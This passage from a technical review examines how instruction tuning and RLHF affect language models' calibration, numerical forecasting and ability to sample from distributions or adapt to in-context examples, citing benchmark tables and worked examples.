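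Tuned models concentrate probability on fewer tokens, mainly when continuing their own text. Li and colleagues found that a tuned model gave its top token an average probability of nearly 0.9 when continuing its own output. Base models averaged well below 0.7 on both their own text and human text. On its own output, the tuned model also gave far fewer tokens than the base model a probability above one in a hundred million, but on human text it had slightly more such tokens. The change is therefore more complicated than a lower temperature.

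The concentration shows up as repeated phrases. The researchers sampled 100 continuations for each of 80 prompts, using nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens up to a set total probability. They set this total at 0.7 for the base models and 0.9 for the tuned ones, so that both produced a similar share of distinct word sequences. Even then, a tuned model's most common ten-token sequence appeared in an average of 60 of the 100 continuations, and about a quarter of the continuations shared a sequence of 25 tokens, roughly a sentence.

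To see where the 100 answers repeated the same text, the researchers aligned them using software that biologists use to compare DNA and protein sequences. They then looked for "anchor spans", stretches of at least 30 characters that occur at the same aligned position in at least 20 answers. On a question about the differences between Python and JavaScript, nearly all of the tuned model's answers followed one skeleton of long anchor spans in the same order, with varied text in between. On a question about gene editing, the tuned model's answers again followed such a skeleton, while the base model's answers had no anchor spans.

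The tuned model's internal activity also contains some information about later text. A simple classifier using a late layer of Llama 2 7B could predict tokens up to three steps beyond the next one, and it was more accurate for the tuned model's own output than for the base model's. The base model's activity also predicted the tuned model's text better than the tuned model's activity predicted the base model's text. This suggests that the tuned model writes within a narrower part of the base model's range.

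Li and colleagues think these effects serve a purpose. A long answer is coherent only if the model can predict what it will write later, so training it to complete tasks favours text whose continuation it can predict. To predict documents written by other people, however, the model has to stay uncertain wherever the writer could have continued in several ways. They therefore expect the trade-off between acting and predicting to outlast current tuning methods. The section on explanations discusses this argument.

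### Measuring calibration

Perplexity shows that a model's probabilities have become worse, but not whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. Measuring calibration shows which. A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct, and likewise for every other probability.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

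> ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × | share correct in bin − average confidence in bin |

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and its confidence always falls in one of three bins.

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

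The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.09. The model got 72 answers right and was too confident in the top two bins.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that ECE depends on the choice of bins and that a model can score well on it without being informative. In the example above, a confidence of 0.72 in every answer would give an ECE of zero but wouldn't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The Brier score avoids this problem. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), and it is lowest only when the probabilities are the true ones.

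### GPT-4 and later models

The best-known result on calibration after tuning comes from GPT-4. OpenAI tested it on part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and plotted the probability the model gave each option (A to D) against how often that option was correct. The base model's confidence generally matched its accuracy. After post-training, the match was significantly worse, although GPT-4's average exam score had barely changed.

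Developers have not followed OpenAI's example in later releases. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine of them, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs of open base and tuned models on MMLU, using the probabilities of all four options and ten bins. They ran each tuned model twice, once on the same raw text as the base model and once with its chat template. The accuracy figures below for tuned models come from the runs with the template.

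| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, raw text | ECE, tuned, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
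| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

All six models became more accurate but worse calibrated after tuning. The average ECE rose from 0.062 to 0.193 on raw text and to 0.220 with the chat template. Most of the increase appears when both versions are given the same prompt, so the unfamiliar format explains little of it. The increase ranged from less than twofold in Llama 3.1 70B to nearly sevenfold in Gemma 3 4B.

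Asking the models to state their confidence as a percentage did not help. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each option in turn, the average ECE was 0.39 for base models and 0.61 for tuned models in chat format. Presenting an answer as the user's rather than the model's own lowered tuned models' confidence that it was true by 16 percentage points on average, and lowered ECE by 0.10. This is an easy partial fix, and it shows that some of the excess confidence depends on whether the prompt attributes the answer to the model or the user.

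*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared Llama 2 with its chat version and found that paraphrasing a question changed the chat model's answers more. Laubrock found a related change when the prompt stated how common each kind of text was. If a prompt raises the stated share of AI-written texts from 50% to 80%, the odds that a text is AI-written should quadruple. Base models adjusted their odds too little, and most tuned models adjusted them too much.

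### Why accuracy can hold while calibration falls

Accuracy depends only on which answer has the highest probability. If the model's confidence in each of the 100 answers in the worked example were raised to 0.99, it would still get 72 right, but its ECE would triple from 0.09 to 0.27.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* why pretraining discourages such overconfidence. Suppose a model gives the first of two possible answers a probability of 0.7 on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Its average log loss is 0.696. Lowering the probability to 0.6 cuts the loss to 0.673, so training pushes the model that way. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They assume that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn.

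Rewarding correct answers pushes a model towards overconfidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the first with a 60% chance of being right and the second with a 40% chance, and the model scores one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. Giving the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time averages 0.52 points (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while always giving the first averages 0.60. The reward is therefore highest when the model is certain of the first answer, even though it will be wrong on 40% of such questions. A KL penalty keeps the model from becoming completely certain, but the reward does not favour a probability of 0.6. Accuracy does not suffer, because the top answer stays the same.

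Nakkiran and colleagues tested their account on open-ended questions in trivia and mathematics. They sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped those that meant the same, and used the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence. Base models of all sizes were well calibrated when they answered directly, while many tuned models were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral 7B, the version with SFT alone was better calibrated than the version that also had DPO. This fits their account, because SFT still minimises log loss.

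Written reasoning worsened calibration even in base models. When they reasoned step by step through school mathematics problems, they were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up a smaller share of the 50 responses than it should have. A base model cannot easily predict its final answer before working through the problem, so the theory does not predict good calibration in this case. A comparison in which only the tuned model reasons would mix the effect of reasoning with the effect of tuning.

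### Tuning that preserved or repaired calibration

SFT can worsen calibration. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that instruction tuning made models overconfident on MMLU, whichever instruction data their developers had used. A model trained to minimise log loss on one set of answers can still be poorly calibrated on other kinds of questions, which may be why this result differs from the Mistral one. Label smoothing, which trains the model to give each correct token a probability slightly below 1, reduced calibration error with a negligible effect on accuracy.

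*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) reports the opposite result, with tuned versions of LLaMA 7B better calibrated on MMLU than the base model. It measured the average squared distance between a model's calibration curve and the ideal line, so its figures are not comparable with ECE. The base model scored 0.0212, and SFT on about 12,000 demonstrations lowered the error to 0.0081. RLHF applied to the SFT version raised it to 0.0102. RLHF applied directly to the base model lowered the error to 0.0162, but that run barely increased the reward, so it is weak evidence of what successful RLHF would do.

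Their own method has the model write a batch of answers, picks the best with a reward model, and trains the model on that answer with ordinary log loss and a KL penalty. This lowered the error of the SFT version to 0.0050, so human preferences can guide training without harming calibration, at least in a small model.

Reinforcement learning can also improve calibration if the reward is suitable. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) describes a method that derives its reward from the model's own confidence in the tokens of its answer. The method improved calibration on mathematics and multiple-choice tests without lowering accuracy, and it improved both in models that had been poorly calibrated.

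The simplest way to correct overconfidence is to adjust the temperature, which requires no retraining. A developer chooses the temperature that gives the best probabilities on questions with known answers, then uses it for new questions. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes this method as widely used and often better than label smoothing. Adjusting the temperature never changes the order of the options, so accuracy stays the same. For the same reason, it cannot undo the losses in the Shannon game, where tuning had changed the order.

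## Forecasting series of numbers

Forecasting is a direct test of continuing structured text, because the model is given a list of past values and writes the next ones. It also tests the model's probabilities, since noise in real series makes the next value uncertain. In comparisons published since 2023, tuned models have mostly been worse than their base models at continuing raw numbers. Often the typical forecast was about as good as the base model's, but a minority were wildly wrong. Some tuned models did much better when the testers asked for a forecast in words.

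### How LLMTime makes a forecast

*Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMTime, a method that gets forecasts from a language model without training it on any series. It writes the past values as text, has the model continue the text many times, and treats the continuations as possible futures.

The way the numbers are written matters a great deal. GPT-3's tokenizer splits 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630, and changing a single digit can produce an entirely different split. LLMTime therefore puts a space between digits, so that each becomes its own token, and a comma between values. It also drops the decimal point, which is redundant when every value has the same number of decimals. With two decimals, the series 0.123, 1.23, 12.3, 123.0 becomes

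> 1 2 , 1 2 3 , 1 2 3 0 , 1 2 3 0 0

Llama models already give each digit its own token. For them the extra spaces only lengthen the text, and they made the forecasts worse.

Before this step, the program divides all the values by one number so that most fall below 1, which saves tokens. It leaves a few above 1 so that the prompt contains examples of values gaining a digit, and the model can then predict values larger than any it has seen.

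The model then writes perhaps 20 continuations, giving 20 values for each future step. The median of these values serves as the best single guess, and their spread shows how uncertain the forecast is.

A tester with access to the model's probabilities can also score the outcome directly. Suppose the next value is 0.537, and the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to 5 as the first decimal digit, then 0.4 to 3 and 0.2 to 7, each given the digits before it. The product is 0.04. This probability covers every value from 0.537 up to 0.538, an interval of width 0.001, so the probability density there is 0.04 / 0.001 = 40. The negative logarithm of the density is the equivalent of log loss for text, and testers can use it to compare the model with ordinary statistical forecasters.

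### Scoring a spread of forecasts

The usual score for a set of sampled forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

> CRPS = ∫ ( F(z) − 1[z ≥ y] )² dz

Here y is the outcome, F(z) is the share of samples at or below z, and 1[z ≥ y] is 0 when z is below y and 1 otherwise. For each threshold z, the squared difference is the Brier score of the forecast that the outcome will be z or less. CRPS adds up these scores over all thresholds, and lower is better. If every sample is the same number, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the outcome.

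A model with varied samples can score better than one with identical samples and the same median, as a constructed example shows. One model's samples are 8, 10 and 12, another's are 10, 10 and 10, and the outcome is 12. Both medians are 10. For the first model, F is 1/3 between 8 and 10 and 2/3 between 10 and 12, so the CRPS is 2 × 1/9 + 2 × 4/9 = 1.11. For the second, F jumps from 0 to 1 at 10, so the CRPS is 2 × 1 = 2.00.

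| Outcome | Samples 8, 10, 12 | Samples 10, 10, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.11 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| 12 | 1.11 | 2.00 |
| Average | 0.89 | 1.33 |

The narrow forecast scores better only when the outcome exactly matches its central prediction. If the three outcomes are equally likely, it scores worse on average, even though both forecasts have the same central prediction. So if tuning raises a model's CRPS, its central predictions may have become less accurate, or they may be unchanged while its forecasts have become too narrow. Distinguishing between these requires a separate measure, such as the error of the median.

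### The results of 2023

Gruver and colleagues tested many models on Darts, a collection of eight real data series that includes monthly airline passengers and sunspots. Among base models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and Llama 2 families, larger models and those with higher scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, made better forecasts.

Chat models did not follow this pattern. At each of Llama 2's three sizes, the chat version mostly did worse than the base version on both CRPS and the log-loss measure, though the chat versions still improved with size. GPT-4 also did worse than GPT-3 on CRPS, even though it was far better at language tasks.

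The GPT-4 result is weak evidence about tuning. GPT-4's tokenizer differs from GPT-3's, and adding spaces does not reliably split its numbers into single digits. OpenAI's interface accepted only chat messages, and GPT-4 discussed the series until the researchers told it to return only numbers. The interface also did not provide the model's probabilities, so the researchers had to use the same settings for every series, whereas they could adjust GPT-3's settings for each one.

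The older model was probably not a base model either. In one of the paper's experiments, "GPT-3" is text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, according to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*. If the Darts comparison also used text-davinci-003, both of its models were trained with RLHF.

Still, the way GPT-4 failed gives some reason to suspect tuning. It did well on artificial series that follow an exact rule, and it combined two patterns, such as a trend and a cycle, more consistently than GPT-3 did. On the noisy Darts series, its predictions were only slightly worse than GPT-3's, but its uncertainty estimates were much less accurate. This resembles the narrow forecast in the constructed example and fits the loss of calibration that OpenAI found on exam questions, though the tokenizer could also have contributed.

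The Llama 2 pairs make a much cleaner comparison because both versions split numbers the same way and Gruver and colleagues could read the probabilities of both. For the two smaller sizes, they chose each version's temperature from the same four values, none above 0.8. This may have put the chat versions at a disadvantage, since an overconfident model needs a temperature above 1. They ran both 70B versions at 1.0. However, the comparison covers only eight data series, and without separate figures for the median, the results don't show whether the chat models made worse predictions or were just overconfident.

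### Growth that later breaks

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison so far. It tests the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1, at both 70 and 405 billion parameters, on the same 200 simulated series. Using simulated series avoids a problem with public collections like Darts, which may be in a model's training data.

Half of the 200 series were simulated epidemics. The simulation divides a population of up to one million into people who can catch the disease, people who have it and people who have recovered. New infections each day are proportional to the product of the first two groups, so they grow roughly exponentially while almost everyone can still catch the disease. Between day 70 and day 149, a public-health measure cuts transmission by 30% to 70%, and cases peak and fall. The models were given only the first 60 days, as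 numbers with no indication of what they measured. The other 100 series followed a straight upward trend throughout.

Each model continued each series ten times using the LLMTime method, with identical sampling settings and no chat markers. The table gives CRPS on the epidemics, with the base score before the arrow and the tuned score after it. The trimmed mean leaves out the most extreme scores at both ends. The last column gives the share of series on which tuning made the score at least ten times worse.

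| Days ahead | Model | Median CRPS | Trimmed mean CRPS | At least tenfold worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 70B | 1,300 → 1,000 | 5,000 → 5,000 | 0% |
| 16 | 405B | 1,500 → 1,500 | 5,700 → 8,100 | 0% |
| 90 | 70B | 270 → 310 | 2,400 → 31,000 | 27% |
| 90 | 405B | 550 → 9,400 | 14,000 → 43 million | 51% |
| 210 | 70B | 190 → 230 | 3,100 → 1.1 million | 41% |
| 210 | 405B | 680 → 23,000 | 67,000 → 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 63% |

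At 16 days, tuning made little difference. At 210 days, the 70B model's median score was only about 20% worse after tuning, but 41% of its forecasts were at least ten times worse. The 405B model's median score was 34 times worse after tuning. The larger model also did worse without any tuning, with a trimmed mean score about 22 times the smaller model's.

Simple arithmetic can produce numbers like 3.6 × 10¹⁶ without any malfunction. A quantity that grows by 20% a day is about 4 × 10¹⁶ times as large after 210 days. A model that continues the earlier growth will therefore be wrong by an enormous amount, and one that lets the growth level off will be wrong by far less. The medians and the shares are better guides than the averages. Plain averages are useless here (the tuned 405B model's is 3.9 × 10⁵⁴), and even the trimmed means show little more than that many forecasts became extremely large.

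Tuning did no such damage on the straight trends. At 210 days, the 405B model's trimmed mean was 5.77 both before and after tuning, and tuning did not make the score ten times worse on any series for either model. The 70B model's trimmed mean worsened from 6.04 to 7.25. This 20% loss is small but statistically reliable, so the straight trends are a slightly weaker control for that model than for the 405B model.

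The unfamiliar format cannot by itself explain a failure that appears only on the epidemics. The tuned models had to continue raw numbers without chat markers for both kinds of series, yet the tuned 405B model forecast the straight trends as well as its base version did.

The cause of the failure is less clear, because the epidemics differ from the straight trends in both their accelerating growth and their break. Elsewhere in the paper, Merrill and colleagues tested nearly 30 models from several companies on epidemics and on straight trends with a sudden drop. More capable models forecast the epidemics worse and the broken straight trends better, which suggests that the failure requires accelerating growth. However, that experiment compared models by capability and did not compare tuned models with base models.

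### What kind of failure this is

The tuned models' worse result on the epidemic series is odd because nothing in the first 60 days reveals the coming intervention. A model that extends the curve exactly has continued the pattern it was given, as a good text predictor should in the earlier example of a list from 1 to 63. The tuned models may have captured the growth at least as well as the base models but extrapolated it too far. The 70B model's median score at 16 days was somewhat better after tuning, which fits this reading.

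Merrill and colleagues attribute the difference between strong and weak models to the upper end of their forecasts. In their larger set of models, the more capable ones placed the upper end higher, in line with the growth so far, while the lower end stayed the same, so their forecasts were wider than those of weaker models. If tuning works in the same way, the epidemic failure is not due to narrowing, and raising the temperature would not fix it. They did not publish this breakdown for the base and tuned Llama models, so the mechanism in those models is still a guess.

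The choice of score can hide the problem entirely. When the same forecasts were scored only on whether the value would pass a given threshold, more capable models did better. If the threshold is a thousand cases, a forecast of ten billion scores well whenever the actual number is above a thousand. Most public tests of forecasting by language models ask yes-or-no questions like this, so they would miss a loss like the one in Llama 3.1.

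Merrill and colleagues warn against blaming RLHF alone, although the tables in their appendix use "RLHF" as shorthand. The instruct models differ from the base models by instruction tuning, safety filtering and training on output formats as well as RLHF, and Meta has not released the intermediate models. They add that their result applies to continuing raw numbers, and that they have not shown the same effect when a tester asks a tuned model for a range of likely values. They chose raw continuation because base models don't reliably follow such requests.

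### Asking for a forecast in words

*Context is Key* (Williams, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) tested both ways of getting a forecast. Its 71 tasks come mostly from real data, such as traffic, electricity use and cash withdrawals. Each task also includes a text with information that the numbers lack, for example that a cash machine will be out of service next week. The score is a version of CRPS that gives extra weight to the period the text is about and penalises forecasts that break a stated limit.

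One of their methods, LLM Processes, resembles LLMTime in that the model continues the series one value at a time. They ran it on base and tuned versions of six models, with and without the text. The table again lists the base score first, and lower scores are better.

| Model | Numbers only | Numbers and text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.311 → 0.378 | 0.236 → 0.539 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.345 → 0.503 | 0.311 → 0.483 |
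| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.306 → 0.383 | 0.262 → 0.264 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.732 → 1.020 | 0.910 → 1.974 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1.070 → 1.515 | 1.731 → 2.158 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 1.821 → 1.318 | 1.995 → 1.937 |

Tuning made five of the six models worse at forecasting from numbers alone. Mixtral, which Williams and colleagues single out as unharmed by tuning, was unharmed only when it also had the text. The smallest Qwen model improved, but both versions forecast so poorly that the improvement means little.

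As with the epidemics, rare, very bad forecasts account for part of the tuned models' worse scores. The researchers also ranked all the methods on each task and averaged the ranks, which limits the influence of any single bad forecast. With the text, the average ranks of the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 8B both rounded to 18.6, although the tuned version's score was over 50% worse. Both tuned Llama 3 models, but neither base model, made forecasts that missed by at least five times the range of the true values.

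Their other method, Direct Prompt, tells the model to write out the whole forecast in a fixed structure. They used it only with tuned models, some of which did better with it than when they continued the series value by value. With the text, the tuned Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.290 using Direct Prompt and 1.974 by continuation, while its base version scored 0.910. Testing only by continuation would have suggested that tuning had made the model much worse at forecasting. The best result, 0.159, came from the tuned Llama 3.1 405B using Direct Prompt. There is no base score for comparison because the model was too large for the researchers to run the continuation method.

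A direct request did not fully close the gap between the tuned and base models. With the text, it improved the tuned Llama 3 70B's score from 0.539 to 0.286, but the base model scored 0.236. On numbers alone, it worsened the tuned model's score from 0.378 to 0.470, while the base model's best was 0.311. For Mixtral, a direct request was worse than continuation with or without the text. Some of the loss in these models therefore came from how the testers asked, but some remained under both methods. Neither method gave the tuned models worked examples of good forecasts, so the remaining gap does not prove that they have lost the ability.

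### Whether language models can forecast at all

If the base and tuned models both forecast little better than guessing, a difference between them may reflect the kinds of errors they make rather than a skill lost in tuning.

There are serious reasons to doubt that language models help with forecasting time series. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) took three popular forecasting systems that contain a language model and removed it or replaced it with a simple attention layer. Accuracy did not fall, and in most cases it improved. In *Revisiting LLMs as Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, Park, Lee and colleagues compared prompted language models with specialised forecasting models, and they warn in their subtitle that small amounts of noise can break large models. Some recent designs leave the forecasting to another model.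 In the system that Jiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *ChronoScribe*, a language model interprets the user's request and explains the result, while a separate model trained on time series produces every number.

Tan and colleagues, however, studied systems in which the language model is one component of a forecaster trained on time series, so a simpler component can learn to do the same job. LLMTime instead relies on what the model has already learned from text. Gruver and colleagues found that it ranked first or second against established methods on each of three benchmark collections, and *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) also cites work in which language models were competitive predictors without any training for the task.

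Williams and colleagues also ran conventional forecasters on the same tasks. On numbers alone, Chronos-Large, a model built for time series, scored 0.326 (lower is better), and the classical methods ARIMA and exponential smoothing scored 0.475 and 0.605. The base versions of Llama 3 70B and Mixtral scored 0.311 and 0.306, slightly better than all three, so they had real forecasting skill. Tuning worsened their scores enough to put them behind Chronos, though still ahead of the classical methods.

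The objection does hold for the small Qwen models. All three base versions were worse than exponential smoothing, a method that needs no training, so their results should count for little either way. The objection also limits the practical relevance of the Llama comparisons, because someone who needs forecasts of plain numbers can use a specialised model, which is far cheaper to run, and loses nothing if tuning has made a chat model worse at forecasting. A comparison can still be evidence of what tuning does to a text predictor, as long as the base model is clearly better than chance.

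Post-training aimed at forecasting can also make a language model better at it. *Rethinking Post-Training Recipes for Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) describes a recipe in which a language model reads some text and revises a specialised model's forecast. Before this training, Qwen3 4B had a normalised average error of 1.625 on kinds of data outside the training set. SFT on worked-out reasoning reduced the error to 0.766, and reinforcement learning reduced it slightly more, to 0.745. These figures measure the accuracy of a single best guess, not of the whole predicted distribution, and the language model starts from the specialised model's forecast. They do show that neither SFT nor reinforcement learning inherently harms numerical prediction.

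## Sampling from a distribution and adapting to examples

Unlike forecasting questions, some tasks with structured text have no single right answer. If a prompt lists a few phone numbers and asks for another, thousands of continuations are equally good, and a model does well over many attempts only if it spreads its probability across them. If the prompt lists one person's answers to a survey, the best a model can do is assign sensible probabilities to that person's next answer. On tasks like these, tuned models have usually done worse than their base models. Much of the decline is in the probabilities they assign, and a fairly small amount of further training can reverse a good part of it.

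### Examples that have to change the model's expectations

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two uses of examples in a prompt, one of which it calls capability elicitation. A tester who wants film reviews sorted into positive and negative might show a base model five labelled reviews. The model can already tell praise from complaint, so the examples mainly show it which task to do and which labels to use. The right label for a sixth review doesn't depend on the opinions in the first five.

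The other task requires what they call in-context steerability. Suppose the prompt contains twenty answers that one person gave to the World Values Survey, and the model has to predict the twenty-first. Pretraining cannot have taught the model what this person thinks, so the model has to start with a rough estimate of how people answer and adjust it to this person with each answer in the prompt.

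A constructed example shows how a model can fail to adapt to examples. Suppose someone has answered yes to 7 of 8 similar questions. If the model's starting belief carries the weight of two earlier answers, one yes and one no, the probability it gives to another yes should be (7 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.80. If the starting belief carries the weight of 100 answers, split evenly, the probability rises only from 0.50 to (7 + 50) / (8 + 100) = 0.53. Sorensen and colleagues suspect that tuning gives models starting beliefs too strong for examples to override, though they did not test this.

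### Tuned models on the Spectrum Suite

To measure steerability, the researchers assembled the Spectrum Suite, more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. The tasks include individual people's survey answers and film ratings, haiku, table rows, and draws from random distributions. The researchers compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B. Each prompt contained a task description followed by examples, up to a total of 1,024 tokens. They measured the log loss on each new answer and, for tasks with a short list of possible answers, whether the model's top choice was correct.

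The researchers tested base models with a single plain format. To be fair to the tuned models, they tried that format and two chat versions, and kept whichever worked best for each model. Llama did best with the plain format, while Gemma and Qwen did best with a long chat instruction to imitate a possibly random process.

Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7, while 33 showed no significant change. (The published counts add up to 75.) Chance cannot explain 35 falls, because if tuning had no effect, a test at the usual 5% level would flag about four comparisons, with falls as common as rises. Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what developers tune models for. On tasks with free-text answers, log loss was worse after tuning in 117 of 144 comparisons, better in 2 and tied in the rest.

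The table shows how results changed on three of the tasks, with the base result first in each cell and the tuned result second. Log loss is the total for a whole answer, not the average per token. In the number game, people see numbers that follow a hidden rule and judge whether another number belongs with them. The model has to predict one person's judgements.

| Task | Measure | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
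|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's survey answers | Accuracy | 42.1% → 40.4% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 41.6% → 39.4% |
| One person's survey answers | Log loss | 1.50 → 4.10 | 1.74 → 4.35 | 1.57 → 1.76 |
| Number game | Accuracy | 64.3% → 65.6% | 69.8% → 71.0% | 62.5% → 67.5% |
| Number game | Log loss | 0.71 → 1.80 | 0.70 → 1.28 | 0.86 → 0.77 |
| Table of chemical data | Log loss | 8.37 → 12.9 | 8.47 → 11.8 | 8.51 → 8.55 |

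On the survey, Gemma's accuracy fell by less than two points, but the geometric mean of the probability it gave to the person's real answer (the exponential of minus the log loss) fell from 0.22 to below 0.02. In the number game, all three tuned models matched the person's judgement slightly more often than their base models did. The tuned Gemma was right about two times in three, but it was so confident when it was wrong that its log loss rose to 1.80, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving yes and no a probability of one half each.

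In this pattern, tuning changes the probabilities but mostly leaves the top answer unchanged. Not all the results fit it, since accuracy fell significantly in 35 comparisons.

Tuning harmed Llama much less than Gemma or Qwen. On the tasks with a short list of answers, tuning raised log loss in all 50 comparisons for Gemma and Qwen. For Llama, log loss rose in 11 comparisons, was unchanged in 11 and fell in 3. On the five tasks set aside for final testing, Llama's calibration error fell on four, while Gemma's and Qwen's rose on all five. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that calibration on exam questions worsened least in the Llama 3.1 models. The damage therefore seems to depend on how a model is tuned.

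The researchers then ran the same experiment on eight ordinary tests, including film-review sentiment, MMLU, HellaSwag and the reading test DROP. Accuracy rose in 8 of 24 cases, stayed level in 13 and fell in 2 (one case is again missing from the counts). The tuned models could evidently read a prompt full of examples and answer in the right format, but they were worse at adjusting their predictions in response to the examples. All the models had between 8 and 14 billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

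### Training on shuffled examples

The researchers propose Spectrum Tuning as a remedy. It trains the base model on the same kind of text as the tests: a description, then examples in random order, each with an output and sometimes an input. Training makes one pass through about 38,800 such sequences. As in SFT, the loss covers only the outputs and their end markers.

One training task consists of a request for a random country in Asia, followed by a shuffled list of answers such as Brunei, Lebanon, Singapore, Laos, Vietnam. When the model predicts the first country, it has only the description to use, so the lowest loss comes from spreading probability over every valid answer. With four equally likely answers, giving each a probability of 0.25 results in an average loss of 1.39, while giving one of them 0.97 and the others 0.01 each results in 3.46. From the second country onwards, the model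 can also use the examples it has already seen. Shuffling keeps it from relying on their order. The researchers leave out the description in a fifth of the sequences, and they exclude the first output of those sequences from the loss because the model would have nothing to predict it from.

Sorensen and colleagues tested the new models on tasks from sources outside the training data. On multiple-choice tasks, the new models had lower log loss than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Their accuracy matched the base models' in 10 comparisons, was higher in 3 and lower in 2. On free-text tasks, they matched the base models in 28 of 33 cases, did better in 4 and worse in 1. So the method mostly restored what ordinary tuning had damaged, and it improved on the base models' probabilities more than on their answers.

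The Spectrum Tuning paper also tested whether a model could match a known distribution from a description alone, such as how people in a given country answered an opinion question. Ordinary tuned models were further from the true distribution than their base models in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama on a task about draws from an urn. Spectrum Tuning beat the base model in 10 of the 21 comparisons, matched it in 10 and did worse in 1.

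The researchers also applied the same training to the tuned models instead of the base models, which provides evidence about whether ordinary tuning destroys the ability. The table gives average log loss on the held-out tasks, scaled so that the standard method scores 1.

| Version | Multiple choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| Tuned | 2.62 | 1.30 |
| Tuned, then Spectrum Tuning | 1.08 | 1.05 |
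| Base, then Spectrum Tuning | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The extra training removed nearly all of the damage on multiple choice and most of it on free text. Most of the ability had probably survived the tuning. The model may instead have learned the skill again, as may have happened in Li and colleagues' attempt to restore text prediction, but that is less likely here. The sequences total at most about 40 million tokens, against trillions in pretraining, and the gains appeared on tasks from other sources. The remaining 5% on free text may be a real loss, or more training might remove it.

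The last experiment tested how varied the models' answers were. On 22 tasks with answers that a program can check, such as naming a prime number below 100, a chemical element or a US phone number, each model wrote 100 outputs. The researchers counted the different valid answers and averaged the counts over the three model families.

| Prompt | Base | Tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
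| Three examples only | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

When the prompt contains only a description, the base models come last because fewer than a fifth of their outputs are valid. Adding three examples to the prompt fixes this, and the base models then produce about twice as many different answers as the tuned models. More than 70% of the tuned models' outputs are valid, but they keep repeating, much as the tuned models' longer answers repeated whole sentences in Li and colleagues' experiment. A test that used only one of these prompts could show either a gain or a loss from tuning, depending on the prompt.

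Spectrum Tuning does not produce an assistant. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the Spectrum-tuned Gemma scored 0.41, compared with 0.44 for the base model and 0.81 for the tuned model. On general knowledge and reasoning, the Spectrum-tuned models scored close to their base models and mostly below the tuned ones.

### Sampling from a distribution that the prompt states

Examples leave some doubt about what the model should infer from them. A prompt can remove that doubt by stating the distribution, for instance by asking for A 70% of the time and B 30%. The tester then sends the same prompt hundreds of times and compares how often each answer appears with the requested percentages.

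The usual measure of the mismatch is total variation distance. With P(x) for the share of answers that were x and Q(x) for the share the prompt asked for, it is

> TV = ½ · Σ | P(x) − Q(x) |

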